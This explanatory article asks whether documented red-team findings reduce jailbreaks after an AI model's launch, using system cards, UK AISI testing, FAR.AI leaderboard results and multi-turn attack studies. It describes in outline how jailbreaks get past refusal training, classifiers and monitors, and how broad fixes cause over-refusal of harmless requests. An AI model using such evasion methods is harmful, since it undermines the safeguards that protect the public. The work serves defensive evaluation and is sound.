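# Do documented red-team findings reduce jailbreaks after launch, and what can a pre-launch baseline show?

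## Red-teaming, jailbreaks and the record made before launch

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose so that its owner can study and fix its weaknesses before somebody else exploits them. The US military used the name in the 1960s for teams that modelled Soviet behaviour, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), and computer security has its own version. Before releasing a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, developers now have testers try to make it produce things they have forbidden, such as working malware or help with a biological weapon. A failure by the model counts as a finding once a tester can describe it in enough detail for the developer to reproduce it.

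The testers mostly look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting the model that get past its safeguards. People keep finding jailbreaks after the release. By then the developer has often published a system card, a report on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards that includes some of the red team's findings. The red team's record and the test scores, as they stood on the day of release, form the pre-launch baseline. A long list of findings doesn't necessarily mean there will be fewer jailbreaks after launch, and it doesn't necessarily show where the next one will come from. The reasons involve how the safeguards work, who attacks them and what gets written down.

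### The layers of safeguards

Commercial chatbots have safeguards both inside and around the model. During refusal training, the developer teaches the model to decline prohibited requests. Classifiers, which are separate automated systems, check the request, the answer or both, and block what looks harmful. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a two-step arrangement for the GPT-5.6 models. A fast classifier picks out conversations that touch on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. A slower one then identifies which kind of threat, if any, an answer poses, and blocks high-risk answers. The two more capable models in the family also have classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity while it writes and can pause an answer halfway for a check.

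Monitoring works over a longer period, with automated systems looking across many conversations for patterns that no single message would reveal. An account that crosses a threshold may go to a human reviewer, and OpenAI can then restrict, suspend or ban it. The company also limits the most sensitive biological and cyber capabilities to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. Engineers call this combination of safeguards defence in depth, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, applies the term to the whole life of a model, from research in sealed test environments to public release.

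A jailbreak works directly against refusal training by presenting the request so that the model no longer treats it as one to decline. That would be enough if there were no other layer, but a classifier is a separate system, and the attacker must also get the request and the answer past it. OpenAI trains its biological refusals separately from its classifiers in the hope that a trick that gets past one will not get past the other.

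Monitoring and bans are harder to defeat with a clever prompt, because they respond to what an account does over time. Each attempt leaves a trace, and a banned attacker has to get a new account. How much this matters depends on how many answers the attacker needs. OpenAI assumes that a biological weapon would take repeated troubleshooting and a serious cyber attack dozens to hundreds of exchanges, so one leaked answer would help the attacker little. This is a reasonable assumption for those two harms, but it is the developer's own, and it doesn't apply where a single answer is enough to do the damage.

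"The model was jailbroken" can mean that someone got past the refusal training alone, or that they got past every safeguard in the product, including the classifiers. The standard jailbreak benchmark in the GPT-5.6 card runs on the model without the full set of production safeguards, so it measures only the refusal training. A product may still be well defended if the model scores low, and a high score doesn't show whether the classifiers work.

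Jailbreaks also differ in breadth. A narrow one unlocks one or a few prohibited requests. A universal jailbreak works across many different requests without redesign, and developers worry about it far more because an attacker who has one can keep making new requests. There is no agreed line between the two. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), from a non-profit that tests AI security, calls a jailbreak universal when it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as chemical weapons. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has instead drafted a sliding scale for cyber jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026), the draft scores a jailbreak zero for scope if it works for one specific action or target, and three if it carries over to at least two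 unrelated categories of attack. The Forum is still taking comments and advises against relying on the draft yet. So long as no definition is standard, a statement that testers found no universal jailbreak means little unless it includes the one they used.

### Who does the attacking

Developers do most of the testing themselves, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (2026) reported in November. Google DeepMind, for instance, has specialist teams that attack its models by hand, and it also runs automated tests. Internal staff know the system best, but they work for the company that wants to release it. Feffer and colleagues suspect that such teams may never recommend blocking a launch, while outsiders who might recommend it usually lack the power to stop one. In the six exercises they examined, from 2021 to 2023, every red team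 found harmful behaviour and no developer held its model back as a result.

Four private contractors spent more than a month testing GPT-5.6 before its launch, and OpenAI notes that such firms often work on successive releases and so build up knowledge of its safeguards. Government bodies do similar work without payment from the developer. Of these, the UK AI Security Institute appears most often in OpenAI's recent card. Some developers also pay outsiders a bounty for each confirmed finding, and some companies run open competitions. Gray Swan (2026), a testing company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, claims a community of more than 23,000 red-teamers. Its public website of test results, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, draws its attacks from 19 such competitions. The company also runs private tests for developers, and it notes that much of the data from developers' internal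 testing never becomes public.

Red teams increasingly automate part of their attacks. OpenAI reports that it used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of GPU time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Such a search can try more variations than any human team could, but it is limited by the techniques it starts from and by the accuracy of the automated judge that decides which attempts succeeded.

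### What a full record would contain

Feffer and colleagues compiled questions that anyone running a red-team exercise should be able to answer, some before it starts, some during it and some afterwards. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI tests in general, adds a few more, including whether the testers used the same version of the model that the public later received and whether the developer ran tests that it never reported. Together, the two lists give a record with six parts.

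| Part | What it states | What a later reader can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The exact version under test, the safeguards switched on, the harms and attackers in view, the areas left untested | Whether a later jailbreak fell inside the tested area |
| Access | What testers could see and use: the public product, a version without safeguards, the classifiers' verdicts | Whether an outsider could have done the same |
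| Effort | Hours, expertise, computing time, money | How hard the system was to break at launch |
| Findings | Each failure, its severity and breadth, and who judged it a success | Whether a later jailbreak is new |
| Fixes | What the developer changed in response, and what it left alone | Whether a known weakness stayed open |
| Retests | The result of repeating the attack, and variants of it, on the repaired system | Whether the fix worked, and how far it reached |

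Published accounts rarely contain all six. In the older exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, only half of the developers shared examples of the harmful behaviour, and none gave the full cost. Details of the fixes were often missing too, so readers could seldom tell whether the developer had dealt with a problem or only noticed it. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published by FAR.AI in early 2025, found a different omission. OpenAI had reported the dangerous capabilities of its o1 model both with and without safeguards, while Anthropic had reported only the results without them and Google only the results with them. Readers need both sets of results to work out how much the safeguards contribute.

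Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) made a more systematic comparison in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They checked three reports from spring 2025, among the most detailed of their time, against 23 criteria for good reporting. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sixteen of the criteria were each met, wholly or in part, by at least one report. No report met the other seven, which included giving a sample question, describing fully how the testers drew out the model's abilities, and naming a result that would have overturned the developer's conclusion. The comparison covers fixed sets of test questions in chemistry and biology, not red-teaming, so it bears on red-team records only by analogy. But a fixed set of questions is easier to describe than a month of improvised attacks, so developers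 are probably no more forthcoming about the attacks.

Recent cards give more detail. The GPT-5.6 card, for example, states how long the outside firms had, what they could see and how much computing the automated search used. But OpenAI calls its account of the safeguards a "public summary" of a longer internal report, and the summary does not list each finding.

The usual reason for withholding a detailed finding is that people could use it as instructions for an attack. Feffer and colleagues repeatedly encountered this concern, especially about tests related to national security, and they add that releasing all the data might overwhelm readers. Published test questions can also end up in the next model's training data, which makes them useless as a test. *Evaluation Cards* also mentions legal and strategic constraints, and the risk that some tests are never reported.

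These reasons justify some omissions much better than others. A working attack is dangerous to publish, but the number of findings, the share fixed, the hours spent and the retest results would give an attacker very little. Feffer and colleagues make the same point about costs. For sensitive details, McCaslin and colleagues' *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), the standard that Reed and colleagues applied, allows a developer to have a third party see the material and vouch for it. Readers then have to trust the third party, but this requires less trust than relying on the developer alone.

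### Predicting, explaining and preventing

People who call red-team records useful may mean that the records help predict how often or where a model will be jailbroken, help explain a jailbreak after it happens, or help prevent jailbreaks by leading developers to fix problems.

In an invented example, a company tests a chatbot for a month before launch and records the results. On requests about explosives, the testers needed about forty hours of work for each jailbreak. On fraud, they found one jailbreak that took so much work that they expected nobody to use it, and the company did not fix it. On malware, they found an easy one, which the company fixed and retested.

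After launch, outsiders need about forty hours for each jailbreak of the explosives safeguards, and they use routes the testers never saw. The record predicted the effort well, but it does not explain these routes and did not stop any of them. In the fourth month, a shortcut to the fraud jailbreak spreads online. The testers had predicted no trouble there and the company had not prevented it, but an engineer can see from the record within minutes which weakness the shortcut exploits. The record did prevent the malware jailbreak from coming back, but it can't be used to estimate how many other malware jailbreaks would appear or to understand them.

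Fixing the problems a red team finds can make its findings look like poor predictors of later jailbreaks. If a developer fixes every documented problem, later jailbreaks have to exploit something else. So when no later jailbreak matches an earlier finding, the fixes may have worked or the red team may have searched in the wrong places, and a reader cannot tell which from the mismatch alone.

Each claim also needs different evidence. Testing a prediction requires comparing baselines with later events over many releases. A single incident is enough for an explanation if somebody can trace its cause. Prevention is the hardest to show because nobody can observe how many jailbreaks there would have been without the fix.

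### Testing, fixing and publishing

Much of the credit given to documented findings belongs to the fixes made in response. A developer learns about a weakness by testing and informs others by publishing, but only fixing the weakness directly changes the system. In the invented case, the malware repair would have held just as well if the company had kept its notes private. A developer can also fix a weakness that no red team found, because a user reported it or monitoring detected it.

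If publication reduces jailbreaks, it must do so through effects of its own. Other developers might read about a weakness and check their own models for it. Researchers might reuse published attacks, such as the 38,961 that Anthropic released from one of its early exercises to help others with testing. Critics and customers might press a developer to fix weaknesses it would otherwise have left alone. But attackers could also use the published findings, which could increase jailbreaks.

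The FAR.AI leaderboard suggests that publishing jailbreaks is an unreliable way to get models protected against them. FAR.AI combined more than 60 public jailbreak techniques into 1,500 attacks and ran them against four leading models in July 2026. It found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. All four developers could have read about the techniques, so publication was evidently not enough to protect the first two models. The test doesn't show whether publication helped protect the other two, because their developers may have found the same weaknesses themselves.

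## How a finding becomes a fix, and how far the fix reaches

A developer can learn of a jailbreak from its own testers, a hired firm or a social media post, and in each case it still has to change the product. This usually takes six steps. Somebody reports the jailbreak, and engineers reproduce it, generate variants, retrain the model or a classifier on these examples, test the repaired system and release it. Any step can fail, and even when all six succeed, the fix may stop only a small part of what an attacker could try.

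### From report to release

A report is useful only if it reaches the developer and contains enough detail to act on. Hired testers have a channel for submitting such reports. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company asks outside firms to submit every step of each attack so that its engineers can replay it. People who find jailbreaks on their own have no duty to report them, and may post them publicly or keep them to themselves.

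The developer also decides which reports matter most. In cybersecurity, OpenAI prioritizes universal jailbreaks over narrow ones, so a narrow finding may have to wait even if the report is good.

Reproducing the finding can be hard because language models pick their words partly at random. An attack that worked once can fail on the next try, and engineers may dismiss a real weakness as a fluke. They also need to check how capable the jailbroken model is, since some jailbreaks make a model comply but perform worse at the task. For GPT-5.6, the outside firms' attacks first had to produce prohibited output on several examples. Those that did were then tested on CyberGym and ExploitBench, two cybersecurity benchmarks with much longer tasks. The first screening excludes attacks that fall just short, though a more patient attacker might have improved them.

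A classifier trained on one working attack may learn to recognise its wording and little else. Engineers can have a language model write many attacks in the same style, aimed at different prohibited requests, and train the classifier on those as well. If the generated attacks are too similar, the classifier still learns only the wording.

Engineers can put the lesson into the model's refusal training or into a classifier. A classifier is usually quicker to change, because retraining the model can disturb its behaviour elsewhere. In *Path to Astra* (2026), an account of its preparations for the next release, OpenAI explained that the improvement in GPT-5.6 came mainly from the system around the model. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the family, did about as well as GPT-5.5 on the benchmark that tests the model alone. Anyone who got past the new classifiers would therefore have found the model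 about as easy to jailbreak as GPT-5.5.

A good retest repeats the original attack and then tries attacks that the engineers did not train on. There is often little time for this. The four outside firms got access to GPT-5.6 on 3 June 2026 and the card came out on 9 July, so engineers would have had only days to reproduce, fix and retest a jailbreak reported in the last week. The UK AI Security Institute red-teams OpenAI's biology safeguards under a standing arrangement that isn't tied to any one launch, which should reduce the time pressure.

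Finally, the fix has to be in the version that customers use. The Decoder reported that a configuration problem kept the institute from checking how well GPT-5.5's final safeguards worked. A fix may also reach only some of a company's models. For example, OpenAI trains separate classifiers to monitor each model's internal activity, because the patterns differ between models. Later updates can also reintroduce an old vulnerability, so OpenAI reruns earlier jailbreaks against new models (regression testing).

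### What a fix can stop

If a tester gets a chatbot to write malware with one prompt, the developer could block that exact prompt, but an attacker would get through again by rewording it. The developer could instead block the technique, which would also stop reworded versions and the same trick applied to other requests, such as for phishing emails. Or the developer could remove the weakness that the technique exploits, which would also stop other techniques that depend on it.

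The original prompt fails after any of these repairs, so you can't tell which of them the developer has made by rerunning it. To find out, you have to test the model with attacks the developer did not train on.

In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues ran such a test on models that are now old. They gave a defence one or a few successful examples of each of six known jailbreak strategies. They then attacked the defended system with new prompts that used the same strategies, and with variants that were not represented in the examples. The targets were GPT-4o and two small open models, each with a classifier that checked the user's request before it reached the model.

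The best of their five defences retrained that classifier. For each strategy, a language model wrote about a thousand imitations of the observed jailbreak, aimed at different harmful requests, and the classifier learned from these and from ordinary harmless requests. Retraining used only one real example per strategy, but it cut the success rate of the known strategies by a factor of more than 240 and that of the unseen variants by a factor of more than 15. For example, if a known strategy and an unseen variant each worked 480 times in a thousand before retraining, the known strategy would work at most twice afterwards and the variant at most 32 times.

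Much of the reduction in successful attacks came from the imitations. When the researchers trained the classifier on the observed examples alone, attacks still succeeded about 12% of the time, averaged over known strategies and unseen variants. With the full set of imitations, this fell to about 1.3%. The number of imitations mattered more than the ability of the model that wrote them.

Another defence used a language model to write text patterns and blocked any request that matched one. Given a single example, it cut the success rate of the known attacks more than fifteenfold, enough to pass most retests. But it lost far more of its effect on unseen variants than the retrained classifier did, so a developer that tested only the known attacks would have thought the two repairs more alike than they were.

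Peng and colleagues write about blocking "whole classes of jailbreaks", but they use "class" to mean one strategy and its variations. Their harder test contains only new variants of the same six strategies, so it can't show whether the fix corrected a deeper weakness. The researchers also chose the variants in advance, and nobody designed an attack after studying the retrained classifier. The paper leaves such attacks to future work.

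Peng and colleagues also assume that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak after the model has answered, and then repairs the system. This doesn't help if nobody notices the jailbreak, or if one answer was enough to do the damage.

### GPT-5.6 before launch

The GPT-5.6 card documents one finding almost all the way from discovery to retest. OpenAI's automated search, which used more than 700,000 GPU hours, found many candidate universal jailbreaks, and the company tested the best of them on CyberGym. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability.

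With the safeguards on, the same attack solved 10.0% of the tasks during the first internal campaign, so the safeguards were already stopping roughly seven-eighths of what the jailbroken model could otherwise do. The attack succeeded only if it got past every safeguard throughout a task, which could involve hundreds of actions. OpenAI then added further protections, and the success rate fell to 0%.

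OpenAI claims the zero only for this attack. The attack ran against many different tasks, so the fix evidently did more than block one prompt. But the figure doesn't measure how the fix performs against reworded versions, the second-best jailbreak, or jailbreaks the search didn't find.

The four private firms also looked for universal jailbreaks, and OpenAI mitigated all of their findings before launch. The firms used a test version of the product that gave them information ordinary attackers don't have. It showed the classifiers' results in real time and the written reasoning of the automated monitor that determines what is blocked. With this access, a firm can find more weaknesses in a month than it could from outside and can immediately see whether a fix has worked.

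The UK AI Security Institute had the same information, plus the exact wording of OpenAI's policies. It tested in several rounds, with fixes in between, and found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round. Some allowed long tasks, such as finding software flaws and building attacks that exploit them. The testers often developed a jailbreak in only hours, and the jailbroken model seemed to keep its abilities on public benchmarks.

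OpenAI is more guarded about the institute's findings than about those of the private firms. It says it "has worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks" that the institute reported, and that the institute expects more red-teaming to find similar ones.

These results are consistent, because a company can fix every finding and still have a product with many more weaknesses of the same kind. The institute's rounds are probably the card's most informative evidence about how far the fixes reach, because each round was in effect a retest by people who were free to try something else. If any fix had closed off the whole class of weaknesses, the next round should have found nothing, or at least taken much longer. It did find something, but it's hard to tell whether it took longer, because OpenAI gives only a general figure of hours. An outsider would probably have needed more time than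 the institute, which had an inside view of the safeguards.

### Whether more jailbreaks followed

The first outside result after launch looked better for OpenAI. FAR.AI's leaderboard test in July found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that an attacker using the same toolkit of public techniques would need to spend more than $14,000 to find one. The headline figures assume a low-effort attacker, and FAR.AI also notes that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models. The UK institute's testers were experts with an inside view of the safeguards. The two results are compatible and suggest that the fixes dealt with many publicly known attacks but not with those a skilled team could invent.

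GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is a better test of the institute's expectation, although it is a different model with safeguards built on those of GPT-5.6. OpenAI reran the cyber jailbreaks from earlier testing, and none led to a working exploit that met the company's criteria on ExploitBench. Systematic variations of established attacks also produced no successful exploit on the benchmark. But when OpenAI searched for new techniques, it found more jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. It added mitigations for these and says it is still testing the mitigations against adapted attacks.

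That pattern is close to what one would expect from Peng and colleagues' work. The old fixes held, even against variants, but did not prevent new techniques from working. The institute was right, at least for Astra, that more testing would find more jailbreaks. OpenAI's short description does not make clear how similar the new jailbreaks were to the institute's.

Four private firms also tested Astra and found no jailbreak that met the criteria. The firms did have findings for GPT-5.6, but the criteria were different. For GPT-5.6, an attack passed the first screening if it produced prohibited output on several examples. For Astra, a jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that the policies were meant to block while leaving the model able to do the work. Some attacks that counted for GPT-5.6 in June might not have counted for Astra in August, so the difference in findings may overstate the improvement.

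OpenAI also claims that the model itself improved, apart from the classifiers. On a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59.0% and Astra refused 91.5%. On a set about high-risk biology, Sol refused 5.8% and Astra refused 97.3%. The comparison overstates Astra's improvement because OpenAI had other models write these prompts specifically to break earlier GPT models, which lowers the older model's score.

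A better reason to take the result seriously is that half of the prompts in each set came from an attacking model whose output OpenAI had not used in training. Astra failed on 8.5% of the cyber prompts. Even if all those failures were on prompts from the unfamiliar attacker, Astra still refused 83% of that attacker's prompts. The same worst-case calculation gives about 95% for high-risk biology. Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers that adjust their approach over a conversation, which OpenAI describes as quite different from the attackers it used in training. So the training carried over to attacks from a new source, which fixing known prompts alone would not achieve. However, OpenAI ran all of these tests itself.

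The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a fortyfold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. The institute has still found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. Better fixes may explain part of the increase in effort, but so may new kinds of classifier or a larger safety budget, and the figure doesn't show how much each contributed.

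### A public jailbreak that nobody fixed

All of this assumes that the developer tries to fix what people find. At DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models for anyone to download, a well-known jailbreak seems to have carried over to the next model.

FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct request for help with weapons, cyber attacks or terrorism. But a jailbreak written for the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2 and shared on social media worked unchanged on V4-Pro for every harmful request tested, and took about fifteen minutes of effort. Two other attacks, which took 45 and 150 minutes, succeeded 99.6% of the time. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

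This failure came at the very start of the cycle. Rerunning the public jailbreak against V4-Pro before release would have revealed the problem. The result doesn't show whether DeepSeek knew about the jailbreak and chose to leave it or never checked, though the difference hardly matters to users. Struppek and colleagues conclude that any changes DeepSeek made to the model's built-in safeguards failed to address the weakness.

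DeepSeek already had plenty of warning that its models were easy to jailbreak. Fortune (2025) reported that in early 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on DeepSeek R1, and all 50 worked. Nothing connects those prompts to the one from V3.2, so this is evidence of a recurring problem more than of a single persistent vulnerability.

Once people have downloaded an open model, its developer can't fix their copies, monitor how they are used or ban anyone from using them. Most of the cycle therefore has to happen before release, and a vulnerability that the developer misses can be exploited for as long as anyone keeps the files. But FAR.AI ran its attacks through DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could have put a classifier in front of the model, so the model's openness doesn't explain why the service was vulnerable.

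xAI is in the same position as DeepSeek. In the July leaderboard test, it cost $58 to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain, and $24 to develop one for cybersecurity alone. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, every weakness FAR.AI found in the four models belonged to a known class of attack that other developers already defend against. FAR.AI promotes a minimum standard built on those defences, so it has a stake in calling the problem fixable. Still, the other two models withstood the same attacks, which is fairly strong evidence that a fix was available.

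### The price of a broad fix

A broader fix tends to make a model refuse more harmless requests. Blocking one exact prompt has almost no effect on ordinary users, because they wouldn't type it. A broader rule has to cover topics where harmful and harmless requests look alike. A virologist and a would-be attacker may ask the same question about growing a virus, and a security engineer tests a company's software with the same tools a criminal would use.

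OpenAI says that its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and it concedes that this hinders legitimate users. It offers them a button to retry the request on a less capable model. OpenAI also expected Astra's launch safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wants.

SecureBio, a biosecurity group, found that the safeguarded version of Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also let through fewer harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99% for Sol.

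Harmless requests are far more common than harmful ones, so the loss of 3.7 percentage points affects many more requests than the gain of 16.7. Suppose, for illustration, that a service gets a million biology requests and one in a thousand is harmful. At SecureBio's rates, Astra would refuse about 167 more harmful requests than its predecessor and about 37,000 more harmless ones. That is more than 200 extra harmless requests refused for each extra harmful one. The real ratio is probably lower, since most everyday biology questions are easier to recognise as harmless than those in a test of safeguards. The trade-off could easily be worth it for a harm as severe as a pandemic virus, but not for one as minor as a rude poem.

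The exchange rate isn't fixed, either. OpenAI's biology tests of the model alone, without classifiers, show how it moved over five models.

| Model | Severe requests handled safely | Dual-use requests handled safely | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.0% | 92.1% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1% | 95.5% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.8% | 92.6% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 91.1% | 98.9% |
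| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 97.0% | 97.8% |

Dual-use requests are those with both legitimate and dangerous applications. GPT-5.4 was safer than GPT-5.2 on all the risky requests but refused about 30% of harmless ones, compared with 15% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.6 Sol refused very few harmless requests but was slightly less safe. Astra was safer than any of the others and refused only 2.2% of harmless requests, about twice GPT-5.6 Sol's rate. Better training can evidently improve safety and reduce needless refusals at the same time, at least on these prompts.

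Developers can also reduce the drawbacks of a broad fix by applying it to only some users. OpenAI makes Astra's refusals stricter for accounts it considers higher-risk, and lets vetted security professionals use a more permissive configuration called Daybreak Blue. Some tasks ask Astra to demonstrate that a software flaw is exploitable, which helps defenders decide what to repair first. OpenAI reports that Astra completes 92% of these tasks under Daybreak Blue and 2.4% under the standard safeguards, so defenders who haven't been vetted lose nearly all of this help.

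Over-blocking can also look like a successful fix, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on any jailbreak test. GPT-6 Luna, a small model from the same family as Astra, refused 87.5% of the cyber jailbreaks, more than the larger GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may come from a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

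## What the tests covered and what they left out

Each red-team result holds only for the conditions under which the testers got it. The coverage of a set of tests is the part of the possible harms, attacks, systems and attackers that the tests sampled. It depends on the harm that testers asked the model to help with, the family of attack they used, the configuration of the system, the access they had, their skill and effort, and the date. If each of these six dimensions had only five options, there would be 15,625 combinations. Testers can examine only a small share of them in depth, and a jailbreak found in one of the others doesn't contradict their results.

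### The harms: GPT-5 and its 5,000 hours

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after what a spokesperson described as about 5,000 hours of red-teaming. SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method* reports that at least three groups of researchers claimed within a day to have jailbroken the model and obtained instructions for explosive devices. Of two security companies, NeuralTrust needed three messages to get instructions for a Molotov cocktail and Tenable needed four. SPLX, which sells protection for AI systems, ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios and gave the model very low scores. SecurityWeek's *Red Teams Jailbreak GPT-5 With Ease, Warn It’s ‘Nearly Unusable’ for Enterprise* quotes the opening of a reply in which GPT-5 agreed to tell SPLX how to build a bomb.

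The 5,000 hours of testing seem to have gone into a different subject from the one these reports cover, so the reports may not show that the time was badly spent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published five weeks after the launch, gives a figure of more than 5,000 hours for tests of the company's biological safeguards, spread over three campaigns. Some of that time may have gone to ChatGPT Agent, a product released in July that operates a computer on the user's behalf.

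More than 400 external testers and experts spent over 9,000 hours testing GPT-5, according to the system card as quoted by CyberScoop. Their priorities were violent attack planning, jailbreaks that reliably evade the safeguards, bioweapons, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. If the 9,000 hours include the 5,000 hours spent on biology, that subject took up more than half of the testers' time.

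The difference in subject explains only part of what happened, because violence was on the testers' list and outsiders still got recipes for an incendiary weapon on the first day. But the testers may have concentrated on attack planning, which is a more serious request than asking how people make a Molotov cocktail. SecurityWeek calls the Molotov cocktail "a common test to prove a jailbreak", and the instructions are much less dangerous than those for a pathogen.

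According to its *GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI took the precaution of treating the reasoning version of GPT-5 as highly capable in biology and chemistry, so it activated its strongest safeguards for those fields. None of the results the three groups publicized in the first day concerned biology, so they don't show whether these safeguards worked.

It's also hard to learn the answer from a lack of public jailbreak reports. After the launch, OpenAI's *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got GPT-5 to answer ten biology and chemistry questions without triggering moderation. The program admitted only vetted testers and bound them to secrecy about all their prompts and findings, so somebody could have won the money without the public hearing of it.

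In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025) of the UK AI Security Institute described an unnamed model that his team took about 5 hours to jailbreak on a narrow set of biological misuse requests, but only about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. He attributes this roughly thirtyfold difference to the developer's investment in protecting a few subjects, and says it explains why a model can look robust in its system card and then produce embarrassing screenshots on Twitter.

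Davies calls time-to-break a "pretty rough" metric, and his comparison covers a single model, so the factor of thirty won't hold everywhere. But even if the difference were much smaller, someone who wants to know about explosives or fraud would need the hours for that subject, because total hours would be nearly useless to them.

### One message or several

Attackers can make the whole attempt in one message or work towards a prohibited answer over several messages that each look harmless. A model that resists single-message attacks may still be vulnerable to attacks spread over a conversation.

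In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested six open models of moderate size. They ran the models on their own machine, without the classifiers and account bans of a commercial service. They first sent each model 100 single-message jailbreaks, then held 1,000 conversations with each, using attacks spread over four messages.

| Model | Success rate, single message | Success rate, four messages |
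|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0% | 75.7% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56% | 59.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 24% | 56.1% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0% | 34.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 21.0% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0% | 5.0% |

Pratap and colleagues conclude that single-turn results "did not predict" multi-turn outcomes for any of the six models, which is a little too strong. Granite's two figures are close together, and failing the single-turn test was a fair warning, since the two models that failed it were also among the three weakest in the multi-turn test. A perfect single-turn score meant very little, because the four models that had one ranged from 5.0% to 75.7% in the multi-turn test.

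The researchers warn against comparing absolute values across the two columns, because the columns come from different attacks and the conversations ran with a monitor meant to flag attacks in progress. The four models with perfect scores can still be compared with each other, since they all faced the four-message attacks under the same conditions. The monitor probably made little difference, as it raised no alarm in 88% of the successful jailbreaks. An automated judge labelled the results, and three people checked only a subset of its labels.

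Safeguards can have the same blind spot. One defence in the audit flags statistically improbable text, which works well against attacks containing machine-generated gibberish. Its inventors had warned that it fails on prompts written by people. The audit used fluent prompts, and the detector flagged nothing in 3,000 runs. A developer could truthfully report excellent test results for such a filter and still have attacks in ordinary English get past it on the first day after launch.

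NeuralTrust and Tenable each jailbroke GPT-5 over several messages. The model's system card had included results from StrongReject, an academic jailbreak benchmark. According to SC Media, GPT-5 did about as well on it as two earlier models. OpenAI has since replaced its StrongReject-based test with a harder one, in which the attacker can adapt and escalate over a conversation. The new scores should be more informative about attacks like NeuralTrust's and Tenable's, though they still depend on which strategies the test includes.

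### The model or the product: GPT-5.5

An attack that works on the bare model can fail against the full product. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that persistent experts could make the model itself fail in biology tests. A classifier caught the most serious of these jailbreaks, and the final product blocked all the high-severity ones that OpenAI had verified.

OpenAI says it evaluates GPT-5.5 Instant, a faster model, without the system-level safeguards, to check that the underlying model behaves well enough. This is sensible because a classifier can hide a model's weaknesses. But the score is a poor predictor of how the product will behave, because the product has extra defences and faults of its own. During the work on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, the UK institute found configuration faults that let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation. Testing the model alone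 would not have revealed them.

Even a few standing instructions can change a result a lot. SPLX tested GPT-5 with no system prompt (the instructions a business gives the model before any customer writes to it), with a basic one, and with one SPLX had hardened. SC Media reports that the safety score rose from 13.6% with no system prompt to 57.1% with the basic one, and the security score from 2.4% to 43.4%. SPLX sells the hardening, so it benefits when the unprotected model looks bad. Still, a company building on GPT-5 could end up with something like either the no-prompt or the basic-prompt setup, depending on what instructions it wrote.

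The GPT-5.5 launch in April 2026 shows that a configuration gap can arise even when people are looking for one. Before the system card was published, the UK institute tested the model's cyber safeguards and found a universal jailbreak. The jailbreak took six hours of expert work to develop and worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied, including tasks the model carried out in many steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify the result because of the configuration problem mentioned earlier.

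OpenAI released the model anyway. It reports that the final configuration blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from its other external campaigns. Those were different jailbreaks, found by different people, and OpenAI doesn't report rerunning the institute's attack on the final version. The record therefore shows that an independent tester broke the earlier safeguards, but it includes no independent result for the safeguards customers got.

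If someone had jailbroken GPT-5.5 for a cyber attack a week after launch, the updates might have failed to stop the institute's jailbreak, or they might have stopped it but not a new one. The record is consistent with both explanations, and it would also have been consistent with no such jailbreak that week.

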